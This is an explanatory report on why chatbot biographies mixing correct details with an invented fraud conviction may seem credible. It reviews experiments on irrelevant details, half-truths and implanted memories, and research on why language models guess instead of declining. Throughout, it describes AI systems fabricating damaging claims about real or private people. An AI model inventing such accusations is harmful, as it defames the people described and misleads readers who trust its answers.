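Readers may infer from correct details that the source is well informed, without calculating anything. If so, a detail should raise their belief in the conviction only when they think the detail is correct, and a detail they know to be wrong should lower it. Learning that the source invents accusations should remove most of the effect of correct details. Readers who have never considered that the source might do this would trust the biography too much, even though their reasoning was otherwise sound.

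People may mistake the ease of processing a statement for a sign that it is true. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, cites research in which people rated statements as truer when they appeared in high-contrast colours, and rhyming proverbs as truer than versions that did not rhyme. Familiar statements are also easier to process. On this account, a biography should be more convincing when more of its details are familiar, and a familiar home town should help even if it is wrong.

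*Coherence with memory.* A statement may feel true when the things it mentions are already linked in the reader's memory. In McLennan's example, a person reads that the Nile flows northwards and later reads that it is the longest river in Asia. The Nile is now familiar, but nothing in the person's memory links it to Asia. Similarly, a familiar home town should not make a claim about a fraud conviction more believable, but a detail that the reader associates with fraud might. McLennan's trivia experiments found no increase in belief for partly familiar claims, as this account predicts.

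The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues proposed that understanding a statement includes accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. If so, distracted readers should believe the conviction more often, whether or not the details around it are correct. A long biography could have the same effect by using up attention, whether its details were true or false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, found that people tended to believe false statements even when nothing distracted them, which suggests that lack of attention is not the whole explanation.

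| Account | What should raise belief in the conviction | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the source | details that the reader believes are correct and hard to find | details that anyone could look up |
| Ease of processing | familiar details and easily readable text | whether the familiar details are correct |
| Coherence with memory | details that the reader associates with fraud | a familiar home town or hobby |
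| A default of believing | distraction while reading | whether the details are correct |

More than one of these mechanisms could operate at once. If Tolvay's cousin believed the claim of a conviction more because the biography gave the right home town, the cousin may have trusted the source more or found the familiar name easier to read. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using correct details that are new to readers and telling only some readers that the details are correct. The details would be equally unfamiliar to both groups, but the informed group should trust the source more.

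## Experiments on irrelevant details

Psychologists have studied the persuasive effect of details mostly in mock trials and true-or-false quizzes. They call a detail *nonprobative* if it relates to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it. Maren Tolvay's rowing, for example, is nonprobative for the claim that she was convicted of fraud.

### Trivial details in eyewitness testimony

Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published two mock-trial experiments in 1988. Participants read about cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other, and some witnesses gave more detail than others. In a civil case, the relative amount of detail affected how credible each side's witness seemed and how participants divided the blame for negligence. In a robbery and murder case, detail in the prosecution witness's account affected judgments of guilt. Some participants said that a witness who gave more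 detail probably also remembered the culprit better.

In the first experiment of a 1989 study by Bell and Loftus, the prosecution witness described items that a customer had dropped in a shop before the crime. The items had nothing to do with the crime, but a more detailed description of them affected judgments of the defendant's guilt.

In the second experiment, the detail came from the defence witness, who said that the defendant was not the culprit and that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". Bell's own summary for Psychology and Society reports that when the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items, 47 percent of jurors voted guilty after the vague description, but only 6 percent did after the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

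Bell and Loftus attributed the effect to what jurors inferred about the witnesses' memory and attention. Jurors thought the defence witness remembered the culprit's face better when the testimony was detailed. This is an inference about the source, like the one in the Bayesian calculation, but it seems to have influenced verdicts only when jurors could compare a witness who remembered the items with one who did not. Someone reading a chatbot's biography of Tolvay normally has no opposing account to compare it with.

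In a later experiment, *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) also found an effect of detail among 283 students who read about a convenience store robbery. The students rated a witness more favourably for naming items when the opposing witness named none, whether the items were typical or unusual purchases.

In four other studies, by Bell and Jones (1994), minor details had no significant effect on judged honesty. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because a witness can seem honest but forgetful. *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (Jones, 1994) is stronger evidence against the effect. Jones varied the amount of trivial detail along with the witness's memory and confidence, and found that detail affected neither judgments of guilt nor ratings of the witness's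 accuracy, competence and consistency.

A witness's memory for trivial details may be a poor guide to whether the witness is right, even when it persuades jurors. Wells and Leippe (1981) found that witnesses who identified the culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details than those who did not. One possible reason is that a witness who studies a face has less time to look at anything else.

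Mistakes about peripheral details can also damage a witness's credibility. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, showed 100 students a video of a bank teller testifying about a robbery. In some versions, a lawyer revealed that she had changed her account of the robber's appearance, which the researchers treated as central, or of peripheral matters such as the model of his car.

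| What the teller had changed | Credibility (0 to 6) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.12 | 32% |
| Peripheral details | 1.88 | 20% |
| Central details | 1.96 | 12% |
| Both | 0.88 | 8% |

Contradictions about peripheral details hurt the witness's credibility about as much as contradictions about the robber's appearance. Only those about his appearance had a statistically significant effect on verdicts, though with 25 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. If readers treat a biography the same way, a wrong school or home town could make them doubt the accusation beside it.

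### Photographs and descriptions of unfamiliar people

Details in a mock trial can suggest something about a witness's memory, but psychologists have also tested the effect of details that should not affect a judgment at all. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) asked students whether celebrities were alive or dead. They borrowed the word "truthiness", meaning a feeling that something is true, from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

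Experiment 1A used 80 names, half fairly familiar and half unfamiliar. Half the names appeared with a photograph of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium. One group of students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and another group judged "This famous person is dead". Both groups had three seconds for each answer. Experiment 1B repeated the test in Canada with new names.

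Students were more inclined to answer "true" when they saw a photograph, whichever claim they were judging. The effect was statistically significant for unfamiliar names but not for familiar ones. But the difference between the two kinds of name was significant only in experiment 1B, so it is unclear how much knowing the person protects against the effect.

Experiment 2 is the closest to a written biography. It used mainly unfamiliar names and gave half the students short descriptions instead of photographs. Each description listed the person's ethnicity, sex, hair, occupation and an object connected with the job, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Experiment 3 used trivia. One claim, which placed peaches and macadamia nuts in a single evolutionary family, came either with a picture of the nuts or on its own. The photographs had a clear effect on difficult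 claims but not on easy ones.

| Experiment | Students | Claims | Added information | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 92 | celebrities are alive, or dead | photograph | 5% |
| 1B | 48 | celebrities are alive, or dead | photograph | 19% |
| 2 | 54 | celebrities are alive, or dead | photograph or description | 17% |
| 3 | 70 | trivia | photograph | 9% |

The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the added information explains after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. In experiment 2, descriptions and photographs had similar effects, but 54 students were too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two. The 17 percent covers both together.

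The same photograph cannot be evidence both that a person is alive and that they are dead. Newman and colleagues suggest that people test a claim by looking for reasons to believe it, and that a photograph or description helps them imagine some. They call these reasons "pseudoevidence". Photographs and descriptions may also increase belief by making claims easier to process. The 2012 experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

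Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) discuss the possibility that people also take a photograph as the speaker's attempt to offer evidence. This could explain why the same photograph supported opposite claims, since each student saw only one kind of claim and might have assumed that whoever supplied the photograph knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues add that it is difficult to separate this explanation from one based on ease of processing using existing research.

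### Seeing claims with and without photographs

Every student in the 2012 experiments saw some claims with added information and some without. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) tested whether the effect depends on seeing both kinds of claim. They ran eight experiments with related photographs, unrelated photographs (such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers) and no photographs.

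They measured the tendency to answer "true" with a statistic called *response bias*:

> c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that a person calls true, F is the share of false claims that the person calls true, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means a stronger tendency to answer "true", regardless of how well the person can tell true claims from false ones. The table shows how this tendency changed compared with claims that had no photograph. Positive numbers mean more "true" answers.

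| Experiments | What each participant saw | Related photographs | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | claims with related, unrelated and no photographs | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| 5 and 6 | claims with one kind of photograph, and claims with none | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| 7 and 8 | only one of the three kinds of claim | −0.02 | −0.06 |

A change of 0.16 would take someone from calling half the claims true to calling about 56 percent true. Experiment 4 used 87 false claims, rated from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). Claims with related photographs averaged 5.25, and those without averaged 5.06.

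The effect disappeared in experiments 7 and 8, which had 301 participants each. Small effects are harder to detect when different people see different versions, but the 95 percent confidence interval for related photographs (−0.11 to 0.07) excludes an effect as large as the one in the other experiments, though not a very small one.

Newman and colleagues think a related photograph makes a claim feel true when the claim is easier to process than the person expects. Claims without photographs set that expectation, so if every claim has a photograph, none feels unusually easy. *Less Is More*, a conference poster by Nettles, Venegas and colleagues (2018), supports this account and reports that photographs affect judgments more when they are rare. Another explanation is that people pay more attention to photographs as a clue when only some claims have them.

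Someone who asks a chatbot about Tolvay and reads one detailed reply is in much the same position as the participants in experiments 7 and 8, which suggests that irrelevant details would have little effect. The effect might be larger for someone who reads about several people and gets a full biography of one but only an accusation against another.

### Later replications

*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,752 participants. Everyone saw some claims with photographs and some without, except one group in the fifth experiment, who saw only the photographs before judging the claims. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Five of the experiments found the effect, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations when the photograph was visible during the judgment and 0.29 when people had seen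 it with the claim earlier. These averages leave out the fifth experiment, which found no significant effect, so they are probably slightly too high.

The average effect of photographs is small. In the fourth experiment, participants called 66 percent of claims true with a photograph and 63 percent without one. Having read the claims once before had a much larger effect, raising the share called true from 56 to 73 percent. The effect of photographs also varied by claim, and photographs made people less likely to believe some of them.

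Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found no significant effect of photographs on perceived truth in three experiments with 87, 91 and 64 participants. In the first, participants rated the truth of statements about subjects such as health and politics on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings averaged 4.06 with a picture and 4.04 without one. The source had a much larger effect, as statements attributed to an expert source averaged 4.36 and those attributed to a layperson 3.73. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect moderate effects, so their results do not rule out an effect as small as King-Nyberg's.

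The effect seems to extend beyond students and to last longer than a few seconds. *Stable Truthiness Effect Across the Lifespan* (2022) reports that it is similar in children and adults. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), the effect remained when people judged the same trivia again 48 hours later without photographs.

King-Nyberg knew of no formal meta-analysis of the effect. After reviewing selected studies in the thesis, King-Nyberg put the typical size at about 0.20 standard deviations, but warned that this may be too high if journals have published positive results more readily than null ones.

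### Accusations and written details

Most of this research concerns photographs, and there is less evidence about written details. In Derksen's *Truthiness and Law* (2019), participants read short stories in which a witness saw an offence. A related but uninformative photograph made the witness seem more credible in both experiments. The second experiment also added irrelevant written information to some stories, but this had no significant effect. Students in the 2012 experiment with descriptions otherwise saw only a name, so a few words could add a lot, whereas Derksen's readers already had a story to help them picture the scene, as readers of a biography do.

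Knowing more about a person may also weaken the effect. Derksen describes a study by Abed, Fenn and Pezdek (2017) in which people judged the personality traits of a hypothetical person. A photograph influenced these judgments much less, and sometimes not at all, when people had also read about the person's interests and routine. This information gave some insight into the person's character, whereas Tolvay's school and hobby would not help a reader judge whether she had committed fraud.

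It is also unclear whether the effect extends to accusations. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge claims that the price of commodities such as manganese would rise or fall. Photographs increased belief in positive claims about the future but had very little effect on negative ones. According to Derksen, photographs increased belief in both positive and negative claims about the past. Derksen also describes a study by Cardwell and colleagues in which photographs encouraged false memories of giving food to an animal but not of taking food away from one. A fraud conviction is a negative claim about the past. The finding on past claims suggests that a photograph might increase belief in it, while the study by Cardwell and colleagues suggests that it might not. None of the claims in these studies accused another person of a crime.

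The accusations in the mock trials came from human witnesses, whose memory jurors had reason to assess. Participants in the photograph experiments mostly judged isolated claims, often under instructions to answer quickly. A reader who takes longer over a biography may be less affected, and King-Nyberg found some evidence that photographs had more influence on fast answers.

Participants also did not know whether the added details were correct. Jurors could not confirm that the culprit had dropped Milk Duds, and students who had never heard of a politician could not tell whether his description was accurate. The experiments are therefore of little help in predicting how Tolvay's cousin, who knows that the home town is right, would react to the accusation. Experiments on half-truths are closer to the cousin's situation because they put true and false statements in the same message.

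## Experiments on messages that mix true and false statements

In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) used made-up social media posts to test whether the true part of a half-truth makes the whole message more believable.

The researchers first asked 383 students to rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified organisms (GMOs) from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They kept statements that students correctly recognised as true or false, as long as liberals and conservatives agreed about them. Then they joined pairs of statements with "therefore", although the second never followed logically from the first. One post began with the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and continued with a false one, "therefore sustainability is about choosing the environment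 over people". Other participants saw the same statements in the opposite order.

In the first experiment, 287 people recruited online each read one post about sustainability. They rated how truthful and how honest it was from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants then saw a message correcting the post, answered questions about themselves and rated the original post again.

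| Premise | Conclusion | Rating before the correction | Rating after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| true | false | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| false | true | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| false | false | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Posts that began with a true premise were rated about one point higher than posts that began with a false one, whether their conclusions were true or false, and all of these differences were statistically significant (p < .01). The truth of the conclusion made no significant difference among posts with a true premise (p = .22) or a false one (p = .83). The kind of post explained about 10 percent of the variation in ratings. The article reports this test as F(1, 282) = 10.43, but a comparison of four groups should have 3 degrees of freedom instead of 1, and only 3 is consistent with the 10 percent.

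Replacing a true conclusion with a false one lowered the rating of posts with a true premise by 0.3 points. With about 70 people in each group, the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 0.8 points, so the experiment could not show that readers ignore a false conclusion completely.

Barchetti and colleagues suggest that a true beginning makes the writer seem credible and readers more accepting, while a false beginning does the opposite. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the order of claims in a biography matters. Maren Tolvay's begins with her birthplace and school and ends with the fraud conviction, so a reader who knew her would recognise several true statements before reaching the false one. However, the posts used "therefore" to present one claim as a consequence of another, and her biography does not link the conviction to anything else in this way.

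### Readers who notice the first statement

The second experiment used posts about GMOs and 425 new participants, who also completed a test of *bullshit receptivity*, the tendency to find profound meaning in empty sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The table shows average ratings before and after the correction.

| Receptivity | True, then true | True, then false | False, then true | False, then false |
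|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 → 2.4 | 3.1 → 2.7 | 2.2 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 1.6 |
| Medium | 3.6 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 2.2 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 2.2 |
| High | 3.9 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.5 | 4.0 → 2.7 | 3.7 → 2.7 |

Before the correction, only people with low receptivity rated posts higher when the posts began with a true statement. Even then, their ratings stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, so a true beginning reduced their disbelief without making them accept the post. People with medium or high receptivity gave all four kinds of post similar ratings.

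Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that people who are impressed by empty sentences accept anything that sounds like an argument, while others check the first statement and then stick to their verdict. A true beginning would therefore mainly influence readers who notice that it is true. But people with high receptivity were not better protected. They rated posts with two false statements 3.7, compared with 2.4 among people with low receptivity.

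These subgroup results need replicating. The article's table gives the same group sizes as the first experiment, which add up to 287 instead of 425, so it is unclear how many people each average represents.

### The effect of the correction

The correction used a technique that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues call the *poison parasite counter*. It attaches a rebuttal to a copy of the misleading message, so that anyone who sees the message again is likely to remember the rebuttal. Here the rebuttal appeared in red text on the post.

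In the first experiment, ratings of all four kinds of post fell by between 0.4 and 0.8 points after the correction (F(1, 282) = 18.09, p < .001). Posts with a true beginning were still rated higher, by about 0.9 points instead of 1.1. Because everyone saw the correction, the experiment cannot show how far ratings would have fallen if people had just read the post twice.

The credibility of posts with two true statements also fell, from 5.3 to 4.5. The researchers intended this, because the "therefore" made even those posts misleading. But in a biography, a correction that lowered belief in the profession as much as in the conviction would be of little use.

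Among people with high receptivity, ratings differed between types of post only after the correction. Their ratings fell by at least one point when a post began with a false statement, but by only 0.3 points, a statistically insignificant drop, when a false conclusion followed a true premise. The correction was therefore least effective for these readers when the falsehood came second, as it does in Tolvay's biography.

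### Ratings of a message and belief in one claim

The main weakness of both experiments is that participants rated the whole post and never said whether they believed the false statement. Someone could have called a post fairly truthful because of its premise while rejecting its conclusion.

Readers may have given more weight to the premise because the rest of the argument depends on it, and this could explain the results of the first experiment without any credibility spillover. Posts with two true statements were rated 5.3, and posts with two false statements were rated 4.0. If the premise counts for 80 percent of the rating, a true premise with a false conclusion would score 0.8 × 5.3 + 0.2 × 4.0, or about 5.0, and a false premise with a true conclusion would score about 4.3. The observed ratings were 5.0 and 4.1, which match these predictions within the margin of error.

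The experiments also had no post that contained only the false statement, so they cannot show whether a true beginning raised ratings, a false beginning lowered them, or both.

*Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using credibility ratings for individual statements. The researchers placed statements that participants did not know to be true or false among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. Participants rated the unknown statements as more credible among the blatantly true ones, whether or not they had seen the unknown statements before. The researchers had not predicted this result, but they found it again in a further experiment without the warning given in the previous one.

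This is good evidence that surrounding statements can affect belief in a separate claim. Part of the difference may have come from the false statements making people suspicious, rather than from trust in the true ones. *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), an experiment with 499 participants, suggests that such suspicion exists, because seeing several pieces of false health and science information in a row made people more likely to judge later information false. It also made their judgments more accurate. Participants could also tell at once that the blatantly true statements were true. Tolvay's cousin could do the same for a statement about her home town, but a stranger could not.

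Pantazi and colleagues also used narratives that mixed true statements with explicitly false ones, and found that people tend to believe false statements even without distraction. They did not vary how many true statements the narratives contained, only whether participants were distracted, so their experiment does not show whether the true statements contributed to this tendency.

### Claims that are only partly familiar

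McLennan's three trivia experiments tested whether a "kernel of truth" makes a new claim more believable. Participants read 40 claims and rated how interesting they were. Later they judged whether each claim on another list was true or false. Some of these claims were new, some were exact repeats, and others repeated only part of an earlier claim, such as one that placed the Nile in Asia.

The table shows how repetition changed the percentage of claims that people called true, compared with entirely new claims.

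| Experiment | Participants | Typical delay | Whole claim repeated | Part of the claim repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 10 minutes | +25 points | −4 (subject), −5 (verb and object) |
| 2 | 208 | 65 hours | +15 points | −2 (subject), +3 (verb and object) |
| 3 | 208 | 61 hours | +13 points | 1 point or less |

Repeating a whole claim always raised belief in it, but repeating only part of the claim never did so significantly. In experiment 1, repeating only the verb and object lowered belief slightly (p = .03).

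McLennan used the later experiments to test two other explanations. The first was that participants might have remembered the original claim after only ten minutes and treated any change as a sign of error. A delay of almost three days should have made the change harder to notice, but partly repeated claims still gained no credibility. The second explanation was that these claims might have felt neither easy nor difficult to process because they appeared among both repeated and new ones. In experiment 3, each participant therefore saw them with only repeated claims or only new claims, and they again gained no credibility.

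The confidence intervals in experiment 3 rule out an increase of more than about 7 percentage points. A smaller effect is still possible, such as the 3-point increase in belief that photographs produced in one of King-Nyberg's experiments. Half of the claims in each test were partly familiar, and McLennan notes that these might have had more influence if they had been rarer and stood out.

These experiments tested familiarity, not knowledge that something is true. Nobody told participants which of the original claims were correct, and McLennan had left out claims that nearly everyone judged true or nearly everyone judged false, so a participant who read that the Nile flows northwards may not have known whether to believe it. That claim was no longer on the screen when the one about Asia appeared. In the half-truth experiments, by contrast, most people recognised the true statement as true,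 and it stood directly beside the false one.

McLennan's results therefore only partly contradict the half-truth effect. They are evidence against the idea that any familiar element makes a false claim more convincing, but a true statement could still do so if readers know that it is true and that it comes from the same source as the false claim. Someone who has only seen the name Maren Tolvay before is in much the same position as McLennan's participants.

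Familiarity may affect belief more when almost the whole sentence is familiar. McLennan describes a study by Silva and colleagues (2017) in which people saw claims such as "Most accidents at work occur on Mondays" and then saw them again with one word changed, such as "Fridays" for "Mondays." People tested immediately rated the altered claims as less true than new ones, but people tested a week later rated them as more true. Similar one-word errors occur in biographies written by AI systems. PerplexityAI, for example, wrote that Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. An accusation unlike anything the reader has seen before would not gain credibility in this way.

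### Small and large fabrications in chatbot answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran an early test with text from a language model. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions and checked that the answers were correct. Then they told it to write two false versions of each answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with substantial, noticeable ones.

One question was about Napoleon's height. The correct answer gave his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below the average for men. In the subtly false answer, he was 5 feet 4 inches and notably short for his time. In the other false answer, he was 7 feet 2 inches and towered over other men.

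The 419 participants each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For 212 of them, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Kind of answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
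| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | not significant (p = .67) |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 | significant (p = .026) |
| Gross fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 | significant (p = .002) |

Participants rated answers with subtle fabrications much more accurate than those with gross ones. Without the warning, they called the subtle versions somewhat or completely inaccurate 25 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the gross versions. They rated the subtle versions somewhat or completely accurate about half the time.

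The instructions to GPT-3.5 varied both how plausible the fabrications were and how much of the answer remained true, so the results do not establish that the correct parts of an answer made its small fabrications believable. A claim that Napoleon was 5 feet 4 inches tall is more believable than a claim that he was 7 feet 2 inches tall, even with no other information about him. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to put the same false height into one answer that was otherwise correct and another that was otherwise wrong.

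Participants also rated whole answers, as in the half-truth experiments. "Somewhat accurate" may fairly describe an answer with one wrong number, so a high rating does not prove that the reader believed the number.

A subtle fabrication can also be important. An invented fraud conviction adds only a few words to Tolvay's biography, and many readers would find it plausible, but it changes their opinion of her more than any other claim. A model could therefore produce a false central claim that is as hard to notice as an error about her height.

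The warning reduced the ratings of false answers by 0.16 and 0.26 points on the five-point scale. These effects are small, but the warning had no significant effect on the ratings of correct answers. The correction in the half-truth experiments, by contrast, also lowered the ratings of posts with two true statements. Because the same warning appeared on every answer, participants could not use it to identify the false ones. They presumably read more critically and relied on what they already knew. A stranger to Tolvay would have no such knowledge to apply to the conviction. The warning also made people click "dislike" on false answers more often, but did not significantly change how often they clicked "like" or "share".

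Nahar and colleagues deliberately produced these fabrications with an older model, so the results provide little evidence of how often current chatbots make such errors or how convincing those errors are.

### True details in invented childhood memories

Some of the clearest evidence that true personal details can help people accept a false event comes from memory research. In *memory implantation* studies, researchers try to convince adults that an invented event happened to them in childhood. They usually tell participants that a parent confirmed the event, then ask them to recall it in two or three interviews.

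Many of these studies put the false event among real ones. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Hyman and colleagues. In it, 51 students discussed real events reported by their parents and one invented event, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody recalled the false event in the first interview. By the third, about 25 percent included false information in their accounts. The experiment shows that people can come to accept a false event presented among true ones, but no group heard about the false event alone, so it is unknown how much the true events contributed.

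Desjardins and Scoboria (2007) falsely told 44 students that each had once put Slime, a children's toy, in a teacher's desk. Some students heard a version with true details from their own lives, such as the teacher's name. After three interviews, judges decided that 68 percent of these students had formed memories or images of the prank, compared with 36 percent of those who heard it without such details. Each group had only about 22 students.

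A genuine photograph can have a similar effect. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, review an experiment in which Lindsay and colleagues used the same prank with 45 students and gave some of them their real class photograph from the time. The photograph was not evidence of the prank, but 78 percent of the students who received it reported at least some memory or image of the prank, compared with 46 percent of those who did not. The figures were 65 and 23 percent when the researchers excluded images that students did not experience as memories. Average belief that the prank had happened, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.59 with the photograph and 2.36 without it.

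These experiments have an advantage over those on half-truths and chatbot answers, because the researchers kept the false event the same, added true details and measured acceptance of the event itself. The prank was also mildly discreditable, although far less serious than a crime.

The percentages can overstate how many people were convinced. Across the implantation studies they reviewed, Brewin and Andrews found that 47 percent of participants reported some kind of memory or image, but only 15 percent had what could count as a full memory. Average belief in the false events mostly stayed in the lower half of the scale, even among Lindsay's students who had seen the photograph.

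The effect may also depend on the claim being about the participant's own past. A teacher's name or a class photograph can remind people of a real classroom, which helps them imagine the prank, and the interviewers often encouraged them to imagine it. A stranger reading about Tolvay has no memories of her, and no parent has vouched for the chatbot. Her cousin could picture her more easily, but would still be judging a report about someone else.

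### The missing experiment

Searches for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied the correct details in an account of a person and measured belief in a false claim about that person. Navarrete and colleagues came closest. They measured belief in individual statements that appeared among other true or false statements.

An experiment on Tolvay's biography could begin by teaching participants her home town, school and profession. One group would then read only the accusation, a second would read it with details they knew were correct, and a third would read it with correct details they had never seen before. A fourth could read it with details they knew were wrong. Everyone would rate only the probability that Tolvay had been convicted. If the effect were as small as the 0.2 standard deviations typical of photographs, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to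 have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between any two groups.

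## Why language models get details right and central claims wrong

For that experiment, researchers would have to write a biography that combines correct details with a false accusation. Language models produce such biographies even when no one asks for a falsehood, seemingly mainly because their training data covers some facts about a person much better than others.

### How recall and invention end up in one answer

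How well a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often its training data repeats it. If forty pages call Maren Tolvay a pharmacist and only one mentions her rowing, the model will be far more likely to generate "pharmacist" than any other profession, but "rowing" may be only one of several likely hobbies. A claim that she has a criminal record would have no basis in the data, which contains nothing about one.

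The model has also learned from other people's biographies, which mostly exist because something notable happened to the person, so they often include an award, a discovery or a scandal. Tolvay's pages mention no such event, so the model's probabilities for one come mainly from those biographies. An award might be the most likely continuation, but a conviction would also have some chance. If that chance were 1 in 500, a chatbot that described 100,000 private people would accuse about 200 of them. After "convicted", the next words tend to name an offence or a punishment. This explanation of the invented event is plausible, but none of the studies below tests it directly.

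The model could also stop or admit that it has no more information, but common ways of scoring answers discourage this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of short factual answers, cites the argument that tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always at least as good. If each wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score 2*p* − 1 on average and would beat "I don't know" only when *p* was above one half.

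According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document about the model's tests and safeguards, many benchmarks of open-ended answers can reward longer responses. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests may therefore make it more likely to fill gaps in a biography than to leave them.

Training on unfamiliar facts can also cause errors. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using made-up people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught a small model some of these facts, then trained it to answer questions. When every training question of one type, such as those about universities, was about people new to the model, its accuracy on the facts of that type it had already learned fell by more than half.

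The model also gave less weight to the person's name when answering. An answer that depends less on the name and more on the surrounding words is more likely to fit biographies in general than that particular person. Including a few familiar facts at the end of training restored the weight on the name and substantially reduced the errors. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

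### Features for known and unknown names

Some models decline questions about people they have no information on. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how this works in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

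Researchers asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature in the model was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

To find out whether these features affect answers, the researchers changed them while the model was running. This technique is called *steering*:

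> new state = old state + α × d

Here *d* is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and α sets the size of the change. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model so that it could not use the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

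These results suggest how a chatbot could make baseless claims about Tolvay. In the experiment, two correct facts were enough for a name to count as known. Tolvay's name might count as known because the model can recall her profession and home town. That recognition could suppress a refusal, even though the model has no information about a criminal record.

However, steering is a drastic change that adds an amount about twice the size of the model's normal internal state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the unknown-name feature and then tested both features at values that occur with ordinary questions. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. This produced only a small fraction of the usual difference in refusals. The same tests did find an effect for a separate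 direction linked to refusing instructions, so the method can detect one.

Che and Li also found that the model answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias. Setting the known-name feature to its usual value for the common name did not give the alias the same advantage, so the feature did not supply the missing knowledge.

A broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names, gave mixed results. In Llama, copying this difference between questions strongly affected refusals, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma, removing it had more effect than copying it. The two features are therefore good indicators of whether a model recognises a name, but how much they normally affect whether it answers is uncertain.

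### Famous people, obscure people and web search

If repetition in the training data matters, models should be more accurate about famous people. Min and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking three systems for biographies of 183 people and having human annotators check each claim against Wikipedia.

| System | Web search | Declined | Claims per biography | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
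| InstructGPT | no | 0.5% | 26 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | no | 14.2% | 35 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | yes | 9.3% | 41 | 71.5% |

The last column leaves out cases where the system declined to answer. ChatGPT's figure fell from 80 percent for people who appeared most often in training data to 16 percent for those who appeared least. Even the most obscure had a Wikipedia page, which a private person like Tolvay would not have.

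Search did not remove the effect of fame. PerplexityAI, which uses search, had the highest overall accuracy, but its share of supported claims still fell by half as people became more obscure. Min and colleagues had expected search to help more, because the system could have copied the right Wikipedia page. PerplexityAI and ChatGPT differed in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of search. For someone with hardly any public record, a search may return nothing useful, or pages about the wrong people, as seems to have happened with Martin Bernklau.

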